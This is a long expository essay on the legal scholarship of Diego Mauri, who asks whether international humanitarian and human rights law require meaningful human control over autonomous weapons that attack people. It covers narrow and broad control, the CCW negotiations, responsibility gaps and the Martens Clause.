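# Diego Mauri on whether international law requires meaningful human control of autonomous weapons

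## Mauri, autonomous weapons and the legal question

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, used nearly the same definition in an October 2025 position paper, according to its *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026). Much of the legal debate about these weapons concerns error. A machine may mistake a civilian for a soldier, or kill more bystanders than the military gain can justify, and there may be nobody to hold responsible afterwards. Diego Mauri, an Italian scholar of international law, is interested in a case without these problems. A machine picks out an enemy soldier whom the law of war allows the other side to kill, and the attack satisfies every rule on how armies may fight. The question is whether anyone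 has broken the law simply because no human decided that this soldier should die.

Mauri sets out the case in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020). He prefers it to cases of error because objections based on error can only be temporary. Many critics argue that current machines cannot make the judgments that the law requires of an attacker. Mauri calls this the "technological objection" and observes that it loses its force once machines do at least as well as soldiers. An objection to the missing human decision does not depend on how well the machine performs, but it is harder to establish in law because a soldier could lawfully have shot the same person. In 2019, Mauri thought that a duty to keep a human decision behind each use of force could become binding, but did not yet bind states.

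Mauri limits the inquiry to force against people. He leaves aside weapons that shoot down incoming missiles, which raise legal questions of their own, as well as cyber weapons and the rules on when a state may go to war.

### Mauri and his writings

Mauri earned his law degree in Milan in 2015 and defended his doctoral thesis at the University of Palermo on 8 March 2019. By then he held a research post at the University of Florence, where he stayed until October 2022. He returned to Palermo on a fixed-term post and has been associate professor of international law there since 17 October 2025, according to his *Curriculum vitae di Diego Mauri* (2026).

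Mauri was a delegate of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, at the Geneva meetings on autonomous weapons in April 2016 and November 2017, according to the Italian Ministry of Defence's biographical note *Diego Mauri*. A longer CV by Mauri (2024) also lists an internship at the same mission in 2015 and another turn as delegate in August 2018. The Holy See wants a ban, and Pope Leo XIV repeated in May 2026 that lethal decisions must stay under human control, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). Mauri's 2020 article is a sympathetic study of that position, and some of the statements it examines come from meetings he attended as a delegate. He does criticize part of the Holy See's case, denying that its appeal to a soldier's compassion works as a legal argument.

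The fullest statement of Mauri's views open to general readers is his thesis, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights Law* (2019). Its four chapters cover the technology, the law of armed conflict, human rights law, and "meaningful human control", ending with the legal status of that idea. His 2020 article covers one part of this subject, the Martens Clause, a treaty clause that keeps people under the protection of "the laws of humanity" and the public conscience where written rules are incomplete. In 2022 he published a book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Protection of the Human Person*, in which he examines, among other things, how far "human dignity" and "humanity" offer legal guidance on the technology. Its chapter list puts human rights law before the law of war, the reverse of the thesis, and includes a separate chapter on the "accountability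 gap", the worry that nobody will be held responsible when a machine kills unlawfully.

Mauri has also written shorter pieces. *LAWS... of Humanity?* (2018) is his critical report on the first session of the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons. LAWS stands for "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the term he used in his earlier texts. His publication list also includes a 2019 article on algorithmic targeting and human rights, work from 2023 and 2024 on states' liability for what their autonomous weapons do, and a 2024 article on the software that helps the Israeli army make decisions.

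### How an autonomous weapon arrives at a target

Armies have long looked for ways to strike from a safe distance, and moral protest has seldom stopped them. Mauri recalls that a Church council banned the crossbow in 1139, with little lasting effect, and that later objections to the machine gun did not lead to a ban. Armed drones took distance about as far as it can go, since the crew may sit in another country, but someone in that crew still watches a screen and decides to fire. An autonomous weapon can remove the attacker from that decision as well as from the battlefield.

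Mauri uses a ten-level scale of autonomy, which he credits to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, to say where the difficulty begins. At level five the computer carries out a suggestion if a human approves it. At level six the human has a limited time to veto it. From level seven upwards the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards, if at all. This degree of independence is harmless in a machine that lands an aircraft, but it concerns Mauri in a weapon's "critical functions", which are selecting a target and attacking it. He adds that people decide how much to delegate to a machine, so if the law does forbid some delegation, it is people who must comply.

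The military has strong reasons to delegate more to machines. A 2016 study by an advisory board to the US Department of Defense, which Mauri discusses, listed fewer casualties, quicker handling of data and faster decisions. Delegation goes further in swarms, large groups of small machines that coordinate among themselves, because one operator cannot follow dozens of them at once. Mauri expects the operator to decide when to launch the swarm and each machine to decide what, or whom, to hit.

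Mauri calls the steps between launch and attack "algorithmic target construction", a term he borrows from *Defending the Boundary*, a 2017 Geneva Academy briefing by the lawyer Maya Brehm. Sensors and databases first supply data on people's faces, movements, contacts and habits, often including many people who will never be targets. Algorithms, sets of rules that turn inputs into outputs, then look for patterns that the designers or the system itself have linked with hostile activity. If a person fits a pattern closely enough, the system treats that person as a target, and an autonomous weapon then attacks.

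Suppose that such a weapon monitors a road near the front. On three nights its cameras record a man who stops at the same bend, digs, and leaves before dawn. In earlier recordings, most people who behaved like this were laying mines. The man's score passes the threshold that the designers set, and the weapon fires. He may well have been an enemy soldier laying mines, which would have made him a lawful target. But although somebody chose the road and the designers set the threshold, no one considered this man in particular.

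Mauri's real-life model is the "signature strike", a type of drone attack that the United States used against suspected terrorists. The operators chose a target by his pattern of behaviour, his "signature", without knowing who he was. In a "personality strike", they knew his identity beforehand. A human gave the final order in both kinds of strike, but an autonomous weapon would take over that step too.

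Mauri argues that a weapon could sort people well enough for military use without understanding what it is doing, long before anyone builds a machine with human-like intelligence. He borrows the legal scholar Harry Surden's example of a spam filter, which catches an email promising extra cash without understanding a word of it. Systems that learn their own rules from data bring a further problem, since even their makers may be unable to explain why a system picked one person and passed over another.

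The thesis calls the resulting decision "categorical", by which Mauri means two things. The machine lacks spontaneity, because its output follows from its program and its data. It also puts people into categories and attacks a person for what he has in common with others. The point about spontaneity seems weaker, because a programmer could add a random element so that the output no longer followed strictly from the data, and nobody would find the killing more acceptable. The point about categories is more serious, but in war human soldiers are also allowed to attack by category, firing on an enemy combatant because he is one. The Geneva Academy briefing discusses the duty to "individuate" force under human rights law separately from the scope for "categorical killing" in armed conflict. If it is wrong for a machine to sort people this way in war, the reason probably has to do with who, or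 what, does the sorting.

Much of this was a forecast when Mauri wrote the thesis, but part of it has since happened. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (2026), Albane Guyot and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, call on states to stop relying on AI systems that generate or recommend targets until international rules are in place. Such a system is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person makes the final choice, but a person who approves every proposal in a few seconds may add very little to the decision. Mauri had already warned of "automation bias", the tendency to accept what a computer proposes, which he thought would grow as computers became more reliable.

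### The law that might apply

Two bodies of law govern the use of force against individuals. International humanitarian law applies in armed conflict. It requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military advantage, and to take precautions, but it permits them to kill enemy combatants, even those who pose no immediate threat. International human rights law protects individuals against states and sets the main standard for the police, who may use lethal force only when they cannot otherwise protect life. Human rights law still applies during war, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2004, so in some situations both apply. Mauri thinks the lack of a human decision raises essentially the same question under each, and he regrets that diplomats have discussed it almost entirely under humanitarian law.

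The diplomats meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its member states held a first meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in 2014. In December 2016 they replaced these informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry's *Ambassador Leonardo Bencini's statement*. The group must adopt elements of a future instrument by consensus by the end of 2026, according to the ministry's *Italy's Participation in the Second 2025 Session* (2025).

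A rule could come from a treaty, from custom or from general principles of international law. Treaties bind the states that join them. Custom arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, and it can bind a state that has signed nothing. By general principles, Mauri means those that belong to the international legal order itself, and he counts humanity and human dignity among the candidates. If an existing principle already forbade states to leave such decisions to machines, a treaty banning autonomous weapons would, as he puts it in the thesis, merely declare that prohibition. Otherwise, states that want these weapons remain free to build them until they agree not to.

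Most participants in the debate now demand "meaningful human control", or say that they accept it. Mauri traces the phrase to Article 36, the organisation that has since turned its attention to AI-based targeting. It used the phrase in a 2013 paper on the British government's policy on autonomous weapons, and the phrase spread quickly through the CCW meetings. Opponents of the weapons said that such control was indispensable, while many supporters promised that armed forces would keep it. Both sides could accept the phrase because its meaning was left open. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Mauri cites, found nearly as many understandings of it as there were people writing about it. Mauri considers this vagueness useful in negotiations but a serious defect in a legal standard. He sorts the competing versions into "narrow" and "broad" ones according to whether a human must deliberate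 on each use of force.

To turn the phrase "meaningful human control" into a legal rule, Mauri has to specify who exercises the control, over which decision, and how close to the moment of attack. He also needs a legal reason, not only a moral one, for requiring it when the target is lawful. And he has to establish whether the requirement already binds states or is only a proposal for new law.

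## How much human control, and when

People who call for meaningful human control can disagree about what the human must do and how far ahead of the attack they may do it. Mauri's 2019 thesis distinguishes narrow control, which requires human deliberation on each use of force, from broad control, which can be met if people designed, programmed or deployed the weapon.

Mauri's question about the lawful target makes sense only if control means narrow control. Under broad control, the enemy soldier in his example could be killed without anyone having thought about him, and nobody would have breached a duty.

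### Narrow control

Mauri starts from a statement Article 36 made at the first Geneva meeting in 2014. The organisation wanted commanders to make deliberative, case-by-case judgments on the legality of individual attacks, and Mauri draws a condition from each part of the phrase. The commander must take an active part, so merely being present is not enough. He must judge the actual situation, including all its particular features. His decision must also concern a specific use of force against a target, which rules out a weapon whose only human input came during programming. Richard Moyes of Article 36 later added that simply pressing a "fire" button is not sufficient.

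An operator with only two seconds cannot find out what he needs to know, so Mauri, citing the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, adds that the human must have enough time to intervene.

According to the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, a commander or operator must in practice be fully aware of the context of the specific attack, be able to notice an unexpected change, keep the power to suspend or abort the attack, and have time to deliberate on the significance of the target. Sharkey accepts a program that offers several targets, as long as the human thinks about the chosen one before attacking. He rejects a program that picks the target itself, whether it asks for approval or allows a short time for a veto, because he expects automation bias to lead the human to accept the program's choice.

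The legal scholar Thompson Chengeta is stricter. He wants humans to judge individual attacks in real time and authorise each use of force, so that a weapon could never proceed just because an operator had not objected. He allows an abort mechanism and requires operators to monitor the weapon while it carries out the decision. He acknowledges that requiring this control amounts to a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

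Mauri leaves it unclear whether the human has to consider each attack or each person, because he writes both of "individual attacks" and of force against "an individual" as if they were the same. An officer who orders artillery fire on a trench decides on one attack without considering each man in the trench. If narrow control required a separate decision about every person, it would rule out ordinary artillery as well as autonomous weapons. The more defensible version is probably that a human must have picked out the particular person or group that the weapon will attack, even if he doesn't know who they are.

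### Broad control

Mauri's main example of broad control is Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Mauri notes that "appropriate" replaces "meaningful", but he is more concerned that the general phrase "use of force" replaces a reference to individual attacks, because a commander can exercise judgment over the use of force merely by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on. At the 2014 meeting, the US delegation complained that "meaningful human control" did not capture everything people do when they develop, acquire, field and use weapons.

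The Biden administration reissued the directive in 2023 and kept the phrase about appropriate levels. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that draws on the *Washington Post*.

People exercise broad control before the weapon is used. Engineers build limits into it, testers establish how reliably it behaves, and a commander who knows the results can predict what it will do. This standard still rules out a weapon whose behaviour nobody could predict. But predictions go out of date. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini cite the Israeli Harpy, which can circle over an area for up to nine hours in search of enemy radar. In that time the enemy may move a mobile radar next to a school.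 They criticise the Dutch government for holding that commanders can exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. They think this may work for fixed targets known in advance, but not for targets that turn up later.

A state's wording may not reflect its policy. Mauri cites a 2018 Austrian statement as an example of the broad reading, because Austria asked for human control over the weapon without mentioning individual attacks. Yet Austria is among the thirty states that Mauri lists in 2020 as calling for a ban.

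### The Holy See's test

The 2020 article relies on a definition from a working paper that the Holy See submitted in April 2016. As Mauri presents it, a machine is under meaningful human control if it meets three conditions. Human supervision must at least make it possible to call off a particular sortie. The operator must know all the machine's possible courses of action well. The environment must be "perfectly circumscribed and known". A weapon that learns or reprograms itself does not meet this definition, because its operator cannot know everything it might do.

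A supervised weapon can also lack meaningful human control. Even if humans control its programming, its behaviour is predictable, and an operator is watching and ready to abort, the operator cannot stop an attack when the weapon selects and fires faster than a person can react. The Holy See therefore counts such a weapon as autonomous. Mauri explains that its test is whether human control is meaningfully present in each engagement.

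The test differs from narrow control as the thesis defines it. A slow weapon in a closed and familiar area could pass even if nobody had deliberated on the target, as long as a supervisor had time to stop it. But the test is stricter about the battlefield, which must be perfectly bounded and known. Hardly any battlefield is, so a literal reading of this condition would exclude nearly every weapon, however good the supervision.

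Mauri confines the article to human targets because he considers attacks on people more morally sensitive. The Holy See's first concern is the relationship of one person to another and the "discovery of the face of the other", which does not apply to an incoming missile. The limit is also practical, because systems that intercept rockets often have to react faster than an operator can, and a test that covered them would rule out weapons to which few people object.

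### One road, three arrangements

Suppose the weapon that monitors a road near the front for men laying mines detects one and alerts an operator. The operator watches the man on live video for several minutes, checks that nobody else is near and that the man is not wounded or surrendering, and then authorises the shot. This is narrow control, and supporters of broad control would accept it too. Sharkey might still object that the program picked the man and the operator only approved. If the operator received two hundred such alerts a night and never refused one, his control would be nominal, even though the procedure was the same.

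The army might instead let the weapon fire unless the operator objects within eight seconds. The man can then die because the operator was looking at another screen. The operator has little time to learn what the man is doing, and nobody has to decide anything, so this is not narrow control. It also fails the Holy See's test if eight seconds are too few for the operator to react effectively. A supporter of broad control could accept the arrangement if tests had shown that the weapon rarely makes mistakes.

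Or a commander might study the road, confirm that civilians have left, and activate the weapon from 2:00 until 3:00. She may have deliberated far longer than the operator with the video, but only about a place, an hour and a type of behaviour. No one considers the man himself when he arrives at 2:40. Her deliberation can be enough for broad control but not for narrow control.

The answer could change if scouts had reported that a particular mine-laying team was on its way and she had activated the weapon against that team. She would then have chosen the target herself, much like the officer who orders fire on a trench. Narrow control is therefore possible despite a delay between decision and shot, at least on the version that allows a decision about a group. But a longer delay makes it more likely that someone else will come down the road.

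### Objections to narrow control

The legal scholar Peter Margulies rejects narrow definitions because humans, including experts, make many errors. Mauri takes this seriously, since putting an operator in charge of each attack may mean that the wrong person is killed more often. One possible reply is that machines and people make different kinds of mistakes. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention image-recognition systems that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a human would easily catch. A person and a machine together may therefore do better than the machine alone, even if the machine is more accurate than the person on average.

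That reply does not help Mauri much, because it is about accuracy and his case assumes an accurate machine. He has to hold that a human decision is worth having even if it leads to some more mistakes. He concedes in the thesis that strong arguments from consequences seem to weigh against narrow control.

Automation bias is a different problem, because it could make narrow control worthless even where an army adopts it. If operators accept whatever the computer proposes, they delay the attack without adding any deliberation. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider the bias worst where the human can only override a decision the machine has already made, which counts against the eight-second veto more than against approval. But to make approval meaningful, an army would have to give each operator fewer targets and more time, and so lose some of the speed it wanted the weapon for.

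France complained at the 2015 meeting that "meaningful human control" was too vague to help define autonomous weapons, and that it might cover systems that were not autonomous at all. The complaint is fair when the phrase is used alone, but weaker against Sharkey's conditions, which a military lawyer could at least try to apply, although people would still argue about what counts as "full" awareness of a situation.

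Amoroso and Tamburrini object to any single standard for all weapons. In a model from 2021 they adapt five levels of control from Sharkey:

| Level | What the program does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing in target selection | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests targets | Chooses which to attack |
| 3 | Selects the target | Must approve before the attack |
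| 4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises and can abort |
| 5 | Selects and attacks | Nothing after activation |

By default, one of the two highest levels of human control, 1 or 2, would apply. States could agree internationally on exceptions, written as if-then rules based on the weapon's mission, surroundings and abilities. Level 4 might be enough if a weapon only defends against objects such as rockets and operates in a sufficiently orderly environment. An ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm would be a reason for stricter control.

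For attacks on people, the model is closer to narrow control than its flexibility suggests. Amoroso and Tamburrini would reserve level 4 for defence against objects. They would allow level 3 where people had already chosen the targets during planning, or where no civilians are present, as in some deserts or on the high seas. They consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful control, unless the limits of time and space are so tight that the targeting decision can reliably count as a human's. The commander who activates her weapon for an hour would probably not meet the model's requirements, though she might if she sent it against the team her scouts had seen. Much of their objection to a uniform standard therefore concerns defensive systems, which Mauri has set aside. The default rule is more useful to him, because a state that wanted less human control would have to persuade the others first.

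### The wording in Geneva

The CCW expert group worked from 2024 on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. In the December 2025 version, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the paragraph on control opens with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The preceding paragraph permits the use of autonomous weapons only in accordance with humanitarian law, and ThePrint described such control as a measure to ensure that the weapons comply with it. The chair had moved the phrase from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

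The phrase "context-appropriate" lets the required control vary with the circumstances, as Amoroso and Tamburrini's model does. But their model has a strict default, and without one the phrase is close to the "appropriate levels" of Directive 3000.09.

The July 2026 draft was more specific. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it set out four measures for putting human judgement and control into practice and required the weapons to be predictable and reliable. The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiations but regretted that it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC proposed prohibiting any autonomous weapon that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profile represents a person. This prohibition would achieve much of the purpose of narrow control without requiring states to agree on a definition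 of control.

On the last day of the talks, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the July draft, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays the *Washington Post*. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable" and a provision requiring humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. That provision came closest to narrow control, although Sharkey would not have been satisfied with a reviewer who had only a few seconds for each target.

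The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains a requirement of "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, as the chair explained the following week in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In the earlier wording, "human" applied to both control and judgment. According to a UN transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

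The agreed wording is compatible with broad control. The definition of the weapons does not settle this by itself, because it covers what a weapon can do and not how an army must use it. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that is *capable* of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). An army can still put a human in charge of each attack by such a weapon, and states could have required this. Instead they dropped the provision on reviewing targets. According to a UN transcript of 4 September, Türkiye said that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood one sub-paragraph to allow autonomous functions within limits that a human has authorised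 beforehand. Russia said the following week that states should choose the forms and methods of control themselves. These are the views of only two governments, and any state may still practise narrow control, but nothing in the agreed phrase obliges other states to do the same.

Something like the narrow distinction survives in the definition. The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the weapon finds its own targets within it, the definition still covers the weapon. States have thus accepted a line between the commander who sends her weapon against a known team and the commander who leaves it to monitor the road for an hour. But they drew that line to define which systems count as autonomous, and they did not forbid what the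 second commander does.

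## Why the law might demand a human decision

The states in Geneva did not forbid autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, but older law might still give a reason to. In his thesis, Mauri looks for that reason in the rules on the use of force, the need to hold somebody responsible, and the principles of humanity and human dignity. He concludes that armies could satisfy the rules, and states could settle responsibility, without human deliberation on each use of force. The only possible reason left is the principles, which are the vaguest part of the law he examines.

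### The rules on the use of force

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at military objectives, combatants and civilians who take a direct part in the fighting. A machine could learn to recognise a tank, but a power station is harder to classify because its status depends on how the enemy uses it or plans to use it. Mauri mentions the Hirgigo power station in Eritrea, which Ethiopia bombed before it had begun to produce electricity. A claims commission later accepted it as a military objective because the Eritrean army was going to benefit from it, a fact no sensor could have detected by observing the building. People are also hard to classify, since a soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and insurgents seldom wear uniforms.

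These are reasons to doubt that a machine can obey the rule. But in Mauri's view, the rule does not require a human to make the distinction. If the weapon on the road reliably held its fire whenever a man raised his hands, it would meet this part of the rule as well as a soldier would.

The case for narrow control looks stronger under the proportionality rule. Many lawyers infer that only a human can weigh harm to civilians against military advantage, because nobody has a formula for doing it. Mauri dismisses this as "smoke and mirrors". Courts ask whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. He thinks the same test can apply to a machine's assessment, and that engineers will sooner or later reproduce the judgment well enough. He may be wrong about the engineering, but if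 so, the weapon fails the ordinary test, and it still doesn't follow that the law requires a human to decide.

A test about a reasonable person may not fit a machine at all. Mauri (2023) returns to this difficulty in *«Chi uccide paga»* ("whoever kills pays"). Courts developed the related standard of an "honest and reasonable belief" for human beings, and a machine presumably has no beliefs. He suggests that investigators would have to be able to question the system and get an explanation of its choice.

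The best textual argument for requiring a human comes from the duty to take precautions, which applies to those who plan or decide upon an attack. That wording sounds like a description of people. They must do everything feasible to check the target and must call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful, which seems to require somebody who is still watching. Some lawyers object that an army cannot call back a cruise missile after firing it either. Mauri would welcome a human override, but he doubts that people could use it in a much faster war and expects that the machine would then have to abort the attack itself.

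Even if only people can owe this duty, they may not have to consider each target. Marco Sassoli, a scholar of humanitarian law whom Mauri cites, argues that people can decide on an attack remotely and well in advance, provided that they set the machine's parameters and make sure it stays within them. The commander who activates her weapon from 2:00 until 3:00 might meet those conditions.

Outside armed conflict the standard is much stricter. Under the right to life, as Mauri summarises it, the police may use lethal force only against someone who poses a serious and real threat, and only if milder measures have failed or would fail. They may not accept the deaths of bystanders in exchange for an advantage, as an army sometimes may. The state must also train its officers properly and choose suitable weapons. Before shooting the man on the road, a police machine would have to establish that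 he threatened someone's life and that nothing less than shooting would stop him, so matching a pattern would not be enough. Maya Brehm doubts that anyone can turn such judgments into algorithms, but Mauri treats her doubt as another technological objection. If a machine could make these judgments better than an officer, the rules on necessity and proportionality would not exclude it.

Human rights law also forbids *arbitrary* killing. Mauri's thesis discusses this ban as a possible "way forward", along with a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. A killing may be arbitrary because it was unreasonable or had no legal basis, and a machine could avoid that by applying good criteria consistently. But the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that a killing has meaning only if someone intends it and has a reason for it, so a death nobody decided on is arbitrary however good the criteria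 were. On Asaro's reading, the ban does require a human decision, but only because of an idea about what people owe one another, so this reading depends on the argument from dignity.

The rules on force, Mauri concludes, require that an attack comply with them and *nihil pluris*, nothing more.

### Somebody to hold responsible

Many people want human control so that somebody can be held responsible for an unlawful killing. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that a weapon is unlawful if its nature makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible. Mauri examines the responsibility of individuals, companies and states, and asks whether only narrow control would close the gap in responsibility.

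A commander who knows that a weapon cannot tell civilians from soldiers, and sends it into a town anyway, is criminally responsible whether or not she approves each shot. Responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon kills civilians and nobody intended or foresaw it. International criminal law does not normally punish negligence, although national law may. Some lawyers would treat the commander as the weapon's superior, because superiors are responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they had reason to know about them and failed to prevent them. But a machine cannot commit a crime, and the commander of a normally reliable weapon would have had no warning. Peter Margulies would adapt the doctrine so that commanders must review how the weapon works and be able to step in, which amounts to broad human control. Mauri adds that criminal law should not punish anybody when nobody was at fault.

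Victims could sue the manufacturer instead, but they may face obstacles that narrow control would not remove. They might have to sue in a foreign court, some countries give military contractors immunity, and the company may have warned the army that the weapon could hit the wrong target. Strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, would help victims, though companies might just charge armies more.

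Mauri considers the state the most promising defendant, partly because it can afford to pay. He argues that a government could not avoid responsibility by saying it only launched the weapon and did not choose the target, since states are already responsible for officials who exceed their orders.

Mauri takes the plea of *force majeure* more seriously. A state can escape responsibility if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. A government could more easily make this plea after an unpredictable malfunction than if an operator had controlled the attack. But Mauri thinks the plea should usually fail. A government that deploys a self-learning weapon after a warning from its manufacturer can hardly call the malfunction unforeseen, and has helped to cause it. Nor can the plea excuse a breach of *jus cogens*, the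 norms from which no state may depart, which he thinks include the right to life and the rules of distinction and proportionality. He admits that the question remains open, partly because the official commentary makes it hard to establish that a state accepted the risk.

States could remove the doubt by agreeing to absolute liability. Under the 1972 space liability convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. Rebecca Crootof proposes strict liability for harm by autonomous weapons, which she calls "war torts". Victims would still struggle to get reparations, as they do now when states claim immunity, and would need to learn why the weapon fired. Mauri thinks they could learn this if people can reconstruct the system's reasoning afterwards, even if no operator had approved the attack.

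Chengeta disagrees. He argues that the gap will close only if humans keep meaningful control after deployment. He worries that victims will lose their right to see an offender prosecuted, and thinks an apology from the person who deployed the machine is a poor substitute for one from somebody who was there. This is a fair objection to a scheme that mostly offers money. But having a human operator does not guarantee that someone is guilty. The operator may make an honest mistake, or take the blame for a machine he had no time to check.

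In his thesis, Mauri had concentrated on whether a state could excuse a breach that resulted from a mistake for which nobody is to blame. In 2023, he argued that there might be no breach to excuse, because the relevant duties require only reasonable care. If an army has tested its weapon and planned the attack properly, and the machine still misidentifies a civilian as a fighter in a way nobody could have prevented, the state has broken no rule. He calls such a mistake a "false positive" and accepts that it exposes a gap in existing law.

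The gap exists even when a human decides on every shot, so narrow control could not close it. In *McCann* (1995), British soldiers had shot suspected terrorists in Gibraltar, wrongly believing that the suspects were about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers' belief was honest and held the United Kingdom responsible only for failings in the wider operation. When a NATO pilot twice hit a passenger train while attacking a bridge in Yugoslavia, no prosecution followed. After an American drone killed civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon called the strike an "honest mistake". States often pay the families in such cases without admitting that they broke the law.

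Courts might close this gap by demanding more care from states, but Mauri thinks this would strain the law. It also would not reach countries such as the United States and China, which no human rights court supervises. He prefers a treaty based on the space convention. Under it, states would compensate victims of false positives without a finding of wrongdoing, and would remain responsible in the ordinary way for deliberate or careless attacks. Victims could go to a monitoring body or to national courts.

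Mauri acknowledges that this is ambitious, and the model has had little success. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 came down in Canada, the Soviet Union paid half of what Canada asked for and did not expressly accept liability. But Mauri needs to show only that states could close the responsibility gap without having a human decide on each shot. He concludes that if autonomous weapons are abhorrent, it is not for reasons of responsibility.

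### When the weapon makes no mistake

Suppose the man on the road is an enemy soldier laying a mine. He is neither wounded nor surrendering, nobody else is nearby, and the weapon kills him. It has broken no targeting rule, so there is no wrongdoer to look for. Mauri calls unlawful killings the "pathology" of autonomous weapons and killings like this one their "physiology", meaning what the weapons do when they work properly. To justify narrow control over every attack on a person, he needs an objection that applies even to killings that break no targeting rule.

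In 2014 the Holy See's delegation argued that decisions over life and death call for compassion and insight, which nobody can program. A soldier might look at a lawful target and decide not to shoot, whereas a machine will shoot once its conditions are met, unless the situation changes. Mauri thinks this argument has moral force but no legal force, because even a human soldier has no legal duty to spare a lawful target.

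He gives more weight to a 2017 statement in which the Holy See objected that a machine registers its target as "only a datum, a set of numbers among others". Catholic teaching holds that God made people in his image, and that they must therefore treat even an enemy as another self. Pope Leo XIV maintained the demand for human control in his May 2026 encyclical. Mauri observes that people who do not share the theology reach much the same conclusion. The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen bases her argument on Kant, and Chengeta bases his on *ubuntu*, an African tradition in which nobody can be human in isolation.

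### From conscience to law

Mauri relies on the Martens Clause to turn this moral objection into a legal one. The clause began as a compromise at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where the military powers wanted to be able to execute civilians who took up arms against an occupier, while smaller states wanted to treat them as combatants. The Russian delegate, Fyodor Martens, proposed a deliberately vague text that appealed to custom, humanity and the public conscience. Later treaties, including the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), repeat it.

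On a cautious reading, the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules, and no weapon has ever become illegal because of it alone. Mauri replies that this reading makes part of the text pointless, since the clause already mentions custom and its references to humanity and public conscience should add something. He follows the Italian jurist Paolo Benvenuti, who considers humanity and public conscience a "universal, and at the same time historically determined foundation" of humanitarian law. In Mauri's version, they stay in the background while treaties and custom deal with a problem, and apply directly when neither does.

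What the principle of humanity requires can grow over time. Early humanitarians wanted to reduce suffering, and in the twentieth century lawyers added human rights and dignity. Mauri argues that humanity now requires human deliberation in every use of lethal force against a person, although whether states have accepted this as law is a separate question. He borrows Asaro's description of human control as "assumed but never stated", and thinks nobody needed to spell it out before because weapons had always depended on people.

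Landmines make this history doubtful. A mine kills whoever steps on it, without anyone having deliberated about that person, and states restricted mines largely because they harmed civilians. Mauri could answer that a mine decides nothing, while an autonomous weapon takes over a decision from a human. But in the thesis Mauri endorses the view that algorithms do not really make decisions either, which makes it harder to distinguish autonomous weapons from mines.

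### Asymmetry in humanity

In Mauri's view, human dignity has the same role in human rights law as the principle of humanity has in the law of war. He believes autonomous weapons offend both by creating an "asymmetry in humanity". Even a drone strike has a person at each end, but when an autonomous weapon attacks, only the target is human. Mauri quotes the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, who remarks that the only human directly identifiable as the cause of death would then be the victim, because his own movements set off the mechanism. A man digging in a road, for example, would be killed because his digging triggered the weapon.

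Mauri argues that it matters whether a human or a machine makes the targeting decision, because algorithms cannot grasp the value of what they act on. They can find efficient means to an end, but they can't ask whether the end is worth pursuing. A program can learn how soldiers behave without understanding that their lives have value. Computers are good at sorting people into the categories that targeting rules use, but Mauri thinks these rules rest on values that can't be reduced to more categories. A human who applies a rule can at least understand its purpose.

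This argument explains what the machine lacks better than it explains why the man on the road is entitled to it. A rifleman who hates his enemy, or who fires in half a second without thinking about the enemy's life, still kills lawfully. Perhaps it is enough that the rifleman was able to understand what he was doing and to hesitate. But that is close to the appeal to compassion, which Mauri rejected as a legal ground.

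Mauri quotes a 2014 article by Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman, who deny that the principle of humanity requires humans to operate weapons. They think it favours whatever means of warfare, human or machine, best protects people. On that view, a machine that killed fewer civilians would be the more humane choice.

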